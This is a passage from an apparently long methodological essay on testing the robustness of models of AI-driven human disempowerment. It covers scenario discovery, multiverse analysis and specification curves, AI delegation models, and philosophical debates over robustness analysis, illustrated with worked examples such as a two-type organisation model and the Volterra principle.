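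Decision rules don't remove this difficulty. The max-min rule picks the policy with the best worst case. With g at 0.2 and b at zero, humans keep 5% of activity under the re-entry programme and nothing under the subsidy, so the rule favours re-entry. The min-max regret rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available policy in the same future. If the gap is just under 4 points, humans end up with 100% under the subsidy and about 25% under re-entry, so re-entry falls short by about 75 points. The subsidy never falls short by more than 25 points, so this rule favours it. Neither calculation includes what the policies cost. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy with the climate, considers max-min decisions often too conservative and finds no method for deep uncertainty that gives policymakers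 a single robust answer.

### Criticisms of boxes

Boundaries between outcomes often don't run parallel to the axes, as the edges of a box must. In the example the boundary is the diagonal line g = b, so every box either misses some AI wins or includes some human ones. An analyst can easily fix this here by adding the gap g − b as an input, because the condition "g − b above 0" has coverage and density of 100%. A variant of PRIM automates this by rotating the axes before it searches.

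Rotation produces combinations of variables that may mean nothing to a decision-maker. One example from ter Horst and colleagues is 0.6 times GDP growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk. They also tested a decision tree that can cut diagonally. It did not outperform PRIM and CART on eight artificial shapes with known boundaries. They warn that chance, strong nonlinearity and tipping points blur the boundary in real models, so some runs near it fail and others succeed.

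Boxes can also be unstable, because a slightly different sample of runs may lead the algorithm to restrict different inputs. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* uses a remedy from machine learning, running PRIM many times on randomly chosen inputs and combining the results. The paper reports that, on three published cases, this method performs better on new data and overfits less than ordinary PRIM. Repeating the resampling test from the biomass example is still sensible, since it takes seconds and identifies the limits that appear in only some samples.

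Better algorithms also can't find a condition that the model leaves out, such as ownership in the two-type model.

### Applications to AI policy

Few researchers have applied these methods to AI policy. The clearest example is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report that uses robust decision making to compare 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation. Its economic model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people did, from vertical automation, which improves processes that are already automated. Sytsma ran each combination through thousands of scenarios with different automation rates, productivity gains and degrees of complementarity between tasks.

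Strong incentives for vertical automation appeared in all the best-performing policy combinations, whichever objective Sytsma chose. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how fast automation spreads by itself. This conditional finding is more useful than a forecast because governments can monitor both quantities. Sytsma's report is less convincing when it defines robustness as the "probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios". Without defensible probabilities for the scenarios, this is only the share of model runs that achieve those outcomes, which changes with the parameter ranges.

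In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares an economy that limits AI to assistive tools with one in which AI agents work autonomously and copy themselves. In a regression tree fitted to the simulated runs, the best predictors of the difference in growth were the rate at which computing power converts into AI agents and the rate of investment in computing. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average but only 2.6 points faster in the median run, so a minority of extreme runs raised the average. Sytsma says the scenarios are not predictions. They also assume that developers have solved AI safety problems, which excludes the futures that matter most for disempowerment.

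Both reports measure economic outcomes, and no published study seems to have used scenario discovery on a model of lost human influence. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls exploratory modelling a "blind spot" in AI governance. Sytsma's work is an exception for economic policy, but the description fits the proposal's own examples, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The proposal recommends that policy groups adapt a shared simulation and use PRIM to find the futures in which their plans fail. It acknowledges that groups that now make different mistakes would then make the same ones wherever the shared model is wrong.

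## Varying the structure of the model

Sensitivity indices and scenario discovery both leave a model's equations fixed. *Robust, Causal, and Incremental Approaches to Investigating Linguistic Adaptation* explains that the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman distinguish parameter robustness from structural robustness. Parameter robustness concerns the range of parameter values over which a result holds, while structural robustness concerns assumptions about the model's causal structure. The best-developed procedure for comparing several defensible versions of a model comes from statistics.

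### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Gao and Xiao (2026) note in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that when 73 research teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy, they disagreed even about the sign of the effect. Teams in such exercises have the same data but make different choices about which cases to drop, how to measure the outcome and what to control for. A single published analysis reports the result of one set of choices.

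In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis, in which the researcher repeats the analysis on every dataset that reasonable ways of processing the raw data would produce, and reports all the results. Others extended the idea to the choice of statistical model. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard implausible or invalid combinations, and run the analysis for every combination that remains. They applied these steps to a study that had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that import more from it. Varying six decisions, such as the search words and the statistical model, gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but in some the interval around it included zero.

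Uri Simonsohn and colleagues introduced a close relative, the specification curve, in 2020. The researcher first identifies the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. A graph then shows their estimates from lowest to highest, with a panel underneath marking the choices behind each one. Finally, the researcher tests the joint significance of all the specifications. One way is to shuffle the column of data that holds the supposed cause, so that any remaining link with the outcome is accidental, then rerun every specification and repeat this hundreds of times. If the real data yield more significant results than almost all the shuffled versions, chance is a poor explanation. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more damage, and the claim did not hold up under reasonable changes to the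 analysis.

*Visualizing vastness*, a guide to plotting such results, uses a simulated example with 1,024 specifications. The effect is significantly positive in 42% of them, significantly negative in 1%, and not significant in the rest. A researcher convinced that the effect must be negative could still find a few negative results to publish. The guide calls these "knife-edge specifications", although they are only rare and don't depend on an exact value.

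### When the branches are modelling choices

A modeller can build a multiverse from the choices behind a formal model, but the significance test doesn't carry over. The two-type model has no sampled data to shuffle and no sampling error. A simulation with random draws does have sampling error, but the modeller can shrink it by adding runs until even a trivial difference is significant.

Summary statistics lose their meaning too. *Stress contagion in school*, which estimated 9,240 statistical models of how pupils affect one another's stress, describes the robustness ratio that Young and Holsteen proposed:

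robustness ratio = mean estimate / √(σ_S² + σ_M²)

Here σ_S is the average standard error of the estimates and σ_M is their standard deviation across models. Young and Holsteen suggest treating a ratio above 2 as robust. In a deterministic model σ_S is zero, so the ratio depends only on the average result and on how much the results vary across the chosen models. A modeller could raise it by leaving out models whose results differ from the rest. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, finds that statisticians working with real data also have no standard procedure for measuring what can be learned from robustness checks, and proposes one that again depends on sampling uncertainty.

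Listing the alternatives and showing every result is still possible. Take 18 versions of the two-type model, all with AI-run organisations growing at g = 10% a year. The versions differ in three ways:

- The premium for human control is constant at 2% (b = 0.02, k = 0), or rises from 2% to 18% as human-run organisations become rare (b = 0.18, k = −0.16), or rises from 2% to 18% as they become common (b = 0.02, k = 0.16).
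- The re-entry rate m is 0, 0.2% or 2% a year.
- Human-run organisations start with 90% or 40% of activity.

The equation factorises into

dx/dt = (1 − x)(kx² − (g − b)x + m)

so the sign of the second factor decides whether the human share x rises or falls. With the constant premium, the share again settles at m/(g − b), here m/0.08, from either starting point.

When the premium is higher for rare organisations, the factor is −0.16x² + 0.08x + m. It is positive at low shares and negative at high ones, so the share settles where the factor is zero, at x = (0.08 + √(0.0064 + 0.64m))/0.32. This share is 50% without re-entry and 68.3% at the highest re-entry rate.

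When the premium is higher for common organisations, the factor is 0.16x² − 0.08x + m. With m = 0.2%, the factor is zero at x = 2.6% and x = 47.4%, so the human share falls to 2.6% if it starts at 40% and rises to 100% if it starts at 90%. With m = 2%, the factor is positive for every x, so the human share rises to 100% from either start.

| Premium for human control | Re-entry a year | Final human share from 90% | Final human share from 40% |
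|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Constant | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Constant | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Higher when rare | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Higher when rare | 0.2% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Higher when rare | 2% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Higher when common | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Higher when common | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Higher when common | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The ten-percent claim, that the human share ends below 10%, is true in 6 of the 18 versions. The zero claim, that it ends at exactly zero, is true in 3, all with m = 0, the only value that allows a total loss. A specification curve of the 18 results would rise in steps, with six results between 0 and 2.6%, two at 25%, six between 50% and 68.3%, and four at 100%. The panel underneath would show that the six results between 50% and 68.3% all come from the premium that is higher for rare organisations.

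A third of the models predict disempowerment, but that fraction, like the share of runs in scenario discovery, is not a probability, because it depends on which models are on the list. Replacing the re-entry rate of 2% with 0.1% would make the ten-percent claim true in 9 of 18 versions. Keeping all three rates and adding 3% and 4% would make it true in 6 of 30. Because the starting share often makes no difference, some versions with the same premium and re-entry rate give identical results, and counting those once gives 4 of 11.

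*Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* has the same problem with a panel of 34 language models. It scores each question by the fraction of models that answer correctly, and warns that the score depends on which models are on the panel and that related models tend to make the same errors. The 18 versions are also closely related, since they share one equation with two types of organisation.

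### Which alternatives are defensible

In 2025 political scientists argued over how many alternative models to test. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, set out to run every combination of their modelling choices. To study the generosity of welfare states, they collected data on 18 possible explanatory variables, such as economic and political conditions, for 33 countries. Any non-empty subset of these variables can serve as the controls, which gives 262,143 sets. They combined these sets with seven samples of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four ways of handling fixed differences between countries or years, and three kinds of standard error, for a total of about 396 million regressions and 3.57 billion estimates.

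Most of the explanations were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. Results were similar when Ganslmeier and Vlandas removed regressions with strongly correlated variables, or kept only the 10% that fitted best. Studies of democratisation and regional public goods showed the same instability, while explanations of people's trust in institutions, which were tested on a larger survey, were more stable. The choice of sample and outcome measure affected the results more than the choice of controls.

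In a letter to the same journal, the sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that a few thoughtful models assess robustness better than billions of regressions. According to her research group's notice, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), combining modeling choices mechanically and selecting models by fit brings in unjustified models, which exaggerate uncertainty and obscure robust findings.

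Selecting by fit can go wrong. Suppose strong unions raise welfare spending partly by helping left-wing parties into government. A regression that controls for left-wing government will probably fit the data better, but it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Keeping the best-fitting 10% would retain that regression.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer in *Reply to Auspurg* that scholars disagree about which choices are justified. Some would test a theory of the welfare state on all rich countries and others only on Western Europe, and there are several rival indices of democracy. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the estimates for union density were insignificant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an insignificant estimate may be imprecise and doesn't contradict a positive effect the way a significant negative estimate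 would.

Auspurg's objection seems stronger for formal models than for regressions. A regression has to use the data, whereas a modeller can invent any number of equations, so a count of all combinations means little unless somebody would defend each one. The modeller should narrow the list before solving any of the versions and give a reason for each exclusion. Linde and colleagues similarly recommend registering the important combinations in advance, because selecting them is another choice that can affect the result.

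Simonsohn's three criteria still work for versions of a model, with small changes. Someone should be able to argue for a version without knowing its result. The version should make sense, for instance by keeping the human share between 0 and 1. If two versions reduce to the same equations, they should count as one.

The hardest of the 18 versions to defend are the two that combine no re-entry with a premium that is higher when human-run organisations are rare. In these versions the premium is worth up to 18 percentage points a year in extra growth, yet nobody ever starts a new human-run organisation. Dropping both leaves the ten-percent claim true in 6 of 16 versions. A critic who thinks re-entry never stops completely would instead drop all six versions with m = 0, which leaves the ten-percent claim true in 3 of 12 and the zero claim false throughout. Someone interested only in societies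 where people still run most organisations would drop the 40% start from the original 18, leaving the ten-percent claim true in 2 of 9. There is a reasonable case for each of these exclusions, so the full table is more useful than any one of the fractions.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas also identify the choices that matter without a significance test, by changing one choice at random and recording how often the result moves into a different class. In the 18 versions, changing the form of the premium switches the ten-percent claim between true and false in 8 of 18 comparisons (44%). Changing the re-entry rate does so in 6 of 18 (33%), and changing the starting share in 2 of 9 (22%). Since the form of the premium changes the answer most often, evidence about how people value human control would be the most useful to collect. The ranking also depends on which options are included. If the only re-entry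 rates were 0 and 0.2%, changing the rate would never alter the answer.

### Robustness checks in two papers on AI delegation

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the output. The worker chooses a probability of delegating, d, and an effort spent on checking, s. The task then succeeds with probability

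p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI system, and φ(s) is the chance that checking reveals an AI error. If it does, the worker redoes the task.

In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The worker's effort also costs the employer 30% of what it costs the worker. Suppose the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, and doing the task has an effort cost of 2 units. By delegating, the worker loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves 2 in effort, a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.6, a net loss of 2. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because the worker has made no mistake.

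Huang and colleagues draw three conclusions: behaviour jumps abruptly between manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation; access to AI lifts some workers above the employer's standard and drops others below it; and over-delegation can be rational. They then relax their assumptions in eight ways. Workers may delegate partially, face time limits, misjudge the AI system, meet tasks of varying difficulty, redo only part of a failed task, or check over several rounds. Output may also vary continuously in quality, and the checking curves may take other shapes. They conclude that their results "do not depend on any single simplifying assumption".

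That conclusion is more accurate for over-delegation than for the jumps. The jump occurs because the worker's gain is proportional to d, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. In the example, a worker whose effort costs 1.39 units delegates nothing, and one whose effort costs 1.41 delegates everything. The partial-delegation variant adds a cost of δd². With δ = 0.1, the second worker delegates only 5%, and full delegation begins at an effort cost of 1.6. Any positive δ turns the jump into a slope, though a steep one if δ is small. Huang and colleagues report this smoothing but still count the variant as support. Over-delegation persists because the interests of worker and employer can still conflict when the worker delegates only part of the work.

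Two of the eight variants (several rounds of checking and continuous quality) reduce algebraically to the original equations, so they could not have given different results. The evidence for most of the others is largely plots for a single set of payoffs. Relaxing assumptions one at a time can also miss the effects of relaxing them together. In the earlier two-type example, the ten-percent claim held with either a little re-entry or a premium that rises with the human share, but failed with both.

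Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an AI agent may operate a person's account on a digital platform. If the platform decides, it can block the agent after the user and the agent's developer have invested in making it work, so they invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. If the user decides, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu favour certification, in which the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard. In their baseline simulation, welfare falls short of the ideal by 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certification.

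They check four predictions in 14 variants and report how many variants support each:

| Prediction | Variants that support it |
|---|---|
| Developers invest less under platform control than under user control | 14 of 14 |
| Some conditions favour platform control and others user control | 11 of 14 |
| The best certification standard beats both other regimes | 13 of 14 |
| Higher baseline risk calls for a stricter standard | 11 of 14 |

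These counts have the same weakness as the 6 out of 18. Nearly all the variants raise or lower a parameter, such as baseline risk or the cost of investment, and the table that defines them doesn't list the amounts. None of them lowers baseline risk. The form of the model barely changes, so the exercise mainly tests parameters.

The list of variants may not match the simulations. The paragraph before it includes an instruction that, if the code differs, "this table should be updated to match the code before submission". This looks like an unresolved drafting note, so readers cannot be sure which changes produced the counts.

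The 13 out of 14 result has another problem. Zhang and Xu say that the best standard in the baseline requires more investment than the developer would choose unaided, so certification might need subsidies or other incentives. Part of certification's advantage therefore comes from compliance that the developer may not deliver. Zhang and Xu say that their numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates, and they call the robustness results mixed. The exercise supports, at most, the claim that the hold-up problem is the most stable of the four predictions when the parameters change.

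### AI agents that build the multiverse

Multiverse analysis takes a lot of work, which AI agents could do cheaply. Gao and Xiao first tested whether such agents would agree with one another, by giving 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed over the same kinds of choices that divide human analysts, but explored a narrower range. For trading volume, whether agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation between them. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Seeing the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mostly because agents copied them.

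Gao and Xiao then divided the work among four agents. One lists the alternative choices in a published paper, and another rates their validity before anyone sees a result. A third runs the valid combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates in all. Each paper took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars. The agents reproduced the original results of all ten.

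The direction of the main finding held in at least 90% of valid specifications for six of the papers. Statistical significance was much less stable, holding in more than half of the specifications for only two papers and in none for two others. Five papers explicitly claimed that their results were robust, but their own data did not support this.

These low survival rates depend on the judgement of the AI agents. For four of the papers, the result depended partly on which kind of significance test the agents had designated as appropriate. An agent that chose the wrong test would have condemned a sound paper. Gao and Xiao keep the papers anonymous to protect their authors, which makes the agents' ratings harder for outsiders to check. The agents are in effect deciding what is justified, a question on which Auspurg disagreed with Ganslmeier and Vlandas.

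Showing people several analyses seems to help them. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people for their beliefs about a question, showed them one or several AI-generated analyses, and asked again. Those who saw several relied less on extreme results, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three. People rarely thought of alternative analyses themselves. The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a typical result.

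Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that researchers could use AI-made multiverses to generate many results and publish the ones they like. The risk is at least as great with formal models, where an agent could produce hundreds of variants of an equation and no data would rule any of them out. Rating the variants before solving them, as Gao and Xiao do with statistical choices, would limit this selective reporting but would not make up for the agents' narrow range. An agent asked to vary the two-type model might change the premium many times without ever adding owners or mixed teams of people and AI, so people who disagree with the model should propose variants too.

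## What agreement between models proves

In all 18 versions of the two-type model in the last section, a larger growth advantage for AI-run organisations never raises the final human share. This agreement may not be evidence about real economies. All 18 versions leave out the same things, such as owners, so nobody believes that any of them is true. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about whether agreement among false models can support a conclusion. Most of their examples come from ecology, where modellers have the same problem.

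### Levins's independent lies

The population biologist Richard Levins started the debate with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would take a lifetime to measure. Modellers therefore have to simplify, and then they can't tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. His remedy was to build several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

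One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three models supported it. The first had a few distinct habitats, and the second had a continuous range of environments over which a species spreads a fixed amount of fitness. Both assumed that natural selection moves towards the best possible population, so Levins added a third model in which the rules of inheritance restrict which populations can exist.

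He also gave an example of a result that fails. The logistic equation describes a population x that grows at rate r until it reaches the capacity K of its environment:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Modellers had derived from this equation the claim that faster-growing species have smaller average populations. Another ecologist had derived the same claim from a model of many predators and prey with no capacity K. Levins rejected it anyway, because he found that the models agreed due to a feature they shared. In both, a high r also makes the population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended r to mean. The claim can reverse if predators remove a fraction p of the population each year. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, it is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

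The philosopher William Wimsatt broadened the idea in 1981. He called something robust if it stays the same under several ways of deriving, measuring or detecting it that are at least partly independent. This covers instruments as well as models. For example, a tape measure and a laser that give the same length are unlikely to share a fault. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume independence on weak evidence. In *Robustness analysis*, a review of the debate, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) treat that warning as its central problem.

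### Orzack and Sober's objection

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that agreement among models is almost never evidence. They treated a robust theorem as a statement R that every model in a set implies, and distinguished three cases:

- If we know that at least one of the models is true, R must be true.
- If we know that all the models are false, R may be true or false, because false premises can imply false conclusions.
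- If we don't know whether any of the models is true, we don't know whether R is true either.

Agreement between models guarantees a conclusion only if one of them is true, and modellers look for agreement because they know that all their models are idealised. Orzack and Sober also argued that competing models of one phenomenon can't be logically "independent", since if one is true the others are false. The models' agreement might reflect only "something common among the frameworks". Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was offering a way to confirm claims without observation.

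In the two-type model, every version with k and m at zero and g above b yields the zero claim. If people in the real world ever start new human-run organisations, all those versions are false, and so is the conclusion they share.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected that they treated each model as simply true or false, when most models are partly true. He split a model into a common core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part V, which differs from model to model. If C with V₁ implies R, C with V₂ implies R, and so on, then

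C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

If the variable parts of the models cover every possibility, one of them must be true, so the shared core C implies the result R by itself. If they cover only most of the plausible range, the modeller can still say that C usually implies R. Levins thought this weaker claim was unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology. Observation plays a part in choosing a credible core and plausible variations, and again in testing the predictions.

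In the two-type model, the core could be that AI-run organisations grow faster than human-run ones when both are common. The 18 versions differ in three choices, which are the variable parts. The ten-percent claim fails in 12 versions, so the core doesn't imply it. The claim about a larger g holds in all 18, but it fails if re-entry grows with the square of g, which none of the versions assumes.

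Levins's reply is logically valid, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Orzack and Sober attacked. Agreement between models shows that R follows from C under many conditions. It does not show that C is true, so a modeller with no evidence for C still has no evidence for R.

### Weisberg's four steps and the Volterra principle

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, a manuscript that the journal *Philosophy of Science* published in 2006, accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks it too abstract to settle what ecologists achieve. He describes their practice in four steps:

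1. Examine a varied group of models and find a result that they share.
2. Find the structure in the models that produces the result.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about the world and state the robust theorem: other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will occur.
4. Vary the situation to find out what breaks the connection.

His example is the Volterra principle, according to which a pesticide that kills both predators and prey shifts the balance towards the prey. The simplest model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently, is

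dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

where V is the number of prey, P the number of predators, r the growth rate of the prey, and m the death rate of the predators. The parameter a sets how fast predators catch prey, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught.

The two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. Dividing the prey equation by V shows that the prey grow at the proportional rate r − aP. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of predators is therefore r/a. The same argument applied to the predator equation gives m/(ab) as the average number of prey. The ratio of predators to prey is then

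(r/a) / (m/(ab)) = rb/m

A pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. The average number of prey rises even though the pesticide kills them, because predators that die faster need more prey to keep their numbers steady.

For the first step, Weisberg adds crowding among the prey to the model by replacing r with r(1 − V/K), and then adds a limit c on how many prey one predator can catch. The table shows average or settled population sizes in the three models when a pesticide lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7. The other values, chosen for illustration, are a = 0.01, b = 0.1, K = 1,000 and c = 20.

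| Model | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| With crowding among prey | 500 | 700 | 50 | 24 |
| With crowding and a catch limit | 575 | 862 | 49 | 14 |

The Volterra principle holds under both changes, but the endless cycle does not, because even a tiny amount of crowding makes the populations settle at steady levels. Someone who had studied only the basic model could not have known which of the two results to trust.

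For the second step, Weisberg takes a diagnosis from an ecology textbook by Roughgarden. The principle appears in models where the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The robust theorem in the third step is that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators wherever this structure is present.

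One way to try the fourth step is to add crowding among predators, for instance because they fight over territory. Subtracting qP² from the predator equation leaves the equilibrium number of predators at r/a, but the number of prey becomes (m + qr/a)/(ab). If q is larger than a, the number of prey depends more on the prey's own growth rate than on the predators' death rate, so the structure is missing. With q at 0.02, the same pesticide reduces the prey from 2,500 to 2,300 and the predators from 100 to 80. The ratio still shifts towards the prey, but their number falls. Weisberg calculates with the ratio but states his theorem in terms of numbers, and the two claims hold under different conditions.

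Weisberg replies to the charge of confirming without observation that the theorem is confirmed by the good reason ecologists already have to think that equations like these can represent populations, not by agreement among the models. He calls this support low-level confirmation, and it lets ecologists treat a mathematical connection between structure and result as a causal one. To predict what will happen in a particular lake, they still need reason to believe that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes.

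This answer is less useful to people who model delegation, because nobody has tracked the shares of human-run and AI-run organisations for long enough to show that the two-type equation can represent them.

### Changing the type of model

Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later added representational robustness to the parameter and structural kinds from the last section. To test it, a modeller keeps the mechanism but rebuilds the model in a different framework. They replaced the equations with agent-based simulations of individual predators and prey, and the Volterra principle still appeared.

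This kind of agreement ought to count for more because the two frameworks need different simplifications, but Houkes and colleagues note that positive examples of it are hard to find. The two-type model fails such a test in small populations because chance often overrides the small advantage that decides the outcome in the equation.

Even the Volterra example is weaker evidence than it looks. Wybo Houkes and Krist Vaesen argued in 2012 that Weisberg and Reisman dropped an agent-based model that didn't show the principle in favour of a more sophisticated one that did. If so, the principle was a test the simulation had to pass, and the simulation's agreement is hardly evidence for it. Calibrating a new kind of model this way is reasonable, but it doesn't check the result.

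### The dispute over false assumptions

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a modest version of Levins's idea. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which drive the mechanism, from tractability assumptions, which are merely convenient. If a result survives swapping one false tractability assumption for another, modellers can be more confident that it depends on the mechanism. The three authors think that whether to call this "confirmation" is mostly a question of terminology. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, likewise settles for "something near enough".

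Economic models predict that firms cluster in the same place when economies of scale are large, firms have market power and transport is cheap. The result holds whether transport costs rise linearly with distance or part of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Kuorikoski and colleagues, who use this example, call two such assumptions independent if nobody has a prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way.

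They were replying to Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who had argued in 2011 that robustness analysis helps people discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's first reason was that some false assumptions always remain. Henry Horn, for example, checked that his model of forest succession didn't depend on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he left other false assumptions untested. Their second reason was that modellers take their alternative assumptions from the same toolbox and may pick ones that preserve the result they want.

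Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that every model has some false assumptions, so a standard that requires removing them all would rule out every model. They also point out that modellers have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile, which makes robustness analysis the work of a community. But they share the worry about a field in which everyone takes the same core assumptions for granted. That worry applies to published models of disempowerment that share assumptions, and the incentive to refute rivals can help only where there are enough rivals.

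### What independence is worth

How much a second model's agreement adds to the evidence depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and a model is twice as likely to yield the claim if it is true (80%) as if it is false (40%). By Bayes's rule, one model that yields the claim doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If a second, independent model agrees, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80%. If the second model is only the first in different notation, its agreement was certain in advance, so the probability stays at 67%. If the second model is equally likely to be independent or a restatement of the first, the probability is 72%.

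Two models are "independent" here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning the first model's result does not help us predict the second's.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the models share an assumption that forces the result whether or not the claim is true, and that otherwise they are independent. The table shows the probability that the claim is true after every model has agreed.

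| Models that agree | Independent | 20% chance of a shared assumption that forces the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 62% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 59% |

Once three or four models agree on a claim, agreement from further models makes the claim less likely to be true. If each model misses a true claim one time in five, ten independent models would all yield it only about 11% of the time. When all ten do agree, a shared assumption is the more likely explanation. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever individual models are fallible and a common assumption might force the result.

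Margherita Harris (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies*, doubts that models can ever be independent in the required sense. Models of the same phenomenon normally share core assumptions, so learning that one of them yields a result makes it more likely that the others will, whether or not the result is true. She concludes that the 2010 argument by Kuorikoski and colleagues relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that isn't feasible. She then tries a weaker kind and finds the argument still fails in most if not all cases. If she is right, the 80% in the first calculation is an upper limit that real pairs of models don't reach.

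### Ruling out rival explanations

In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed an account of robustness that does not require models to be independent. A new model is worth building if it can discriminate between explanations of the results so far. One explanation of the Volterra principle is that it reflects how predation works, and another is that it is a by-product of assuming that prey can multiply without limit. The two explanations predict different results for a model with crowding among the prey. The principle held in that model, which rules out the second explanation. Rerunning the basic model with a slightly different r would have added nothing, because both explanations predict the same result.

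This advice is useful for choosing which variants to build. In the two-type model, the total loss of human activity could come from the growth gap or from the absence of re-entry. Adding a little re-entry separates these explanations, because the loss is then no longer total. Varying g over a thousand values with m still at zero would not separate them. But the method only eliminates explanations of why a model gives its result. A result that depends only on the mechanism could still be false if the real economy doesn't contain that mechanism.

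In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen make a related criticism of Weisberg. Modellers have to choose a family of models to compare before the first step, and the analysis can't make that family more credible. Houkes and Vaesen imagine a physicist who studies weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface and finds that many such models behave alike. Seeing the same behaviour in a real system is a reason to believe in the shared structure only if ignoring friction was reasonable. If the physicist instead places no limits on the family, any common structure may be an artefact of which models were examined.

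*Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* (Lehtinen 2018) explores whether robustness can confirm a result indirectly. A result may gain support if the models that yield it also yield other results that observations have confirmed. Climate models can gain support this way because they reproduce past temperatures. A model of a society that has never existed would first have to predict something people can observe, such as how fast particular industries hand over decisions.

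Houkes and colleagues list other reasons to vary a model, even if agreement between models proves little. Varying a model can suggest a causal hypothesis and the conditions under which it should hold, or show how strongly a cause acts across its range. Finding that a result disappears in a new model can be as valuable as finding that it holds, because it leads the modeller to an assumption that the result depended on.

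### A test case from the sociology of science

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in simulations that communities of scientists can learn more reliably when they communicate less. In his model, scientists choose between an old method, which they know succeeds half the time, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. Each round, those who think it is better try it many times, while the others use the old one and so learn nothing new. Everyone then updates by Bayes's rule on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.

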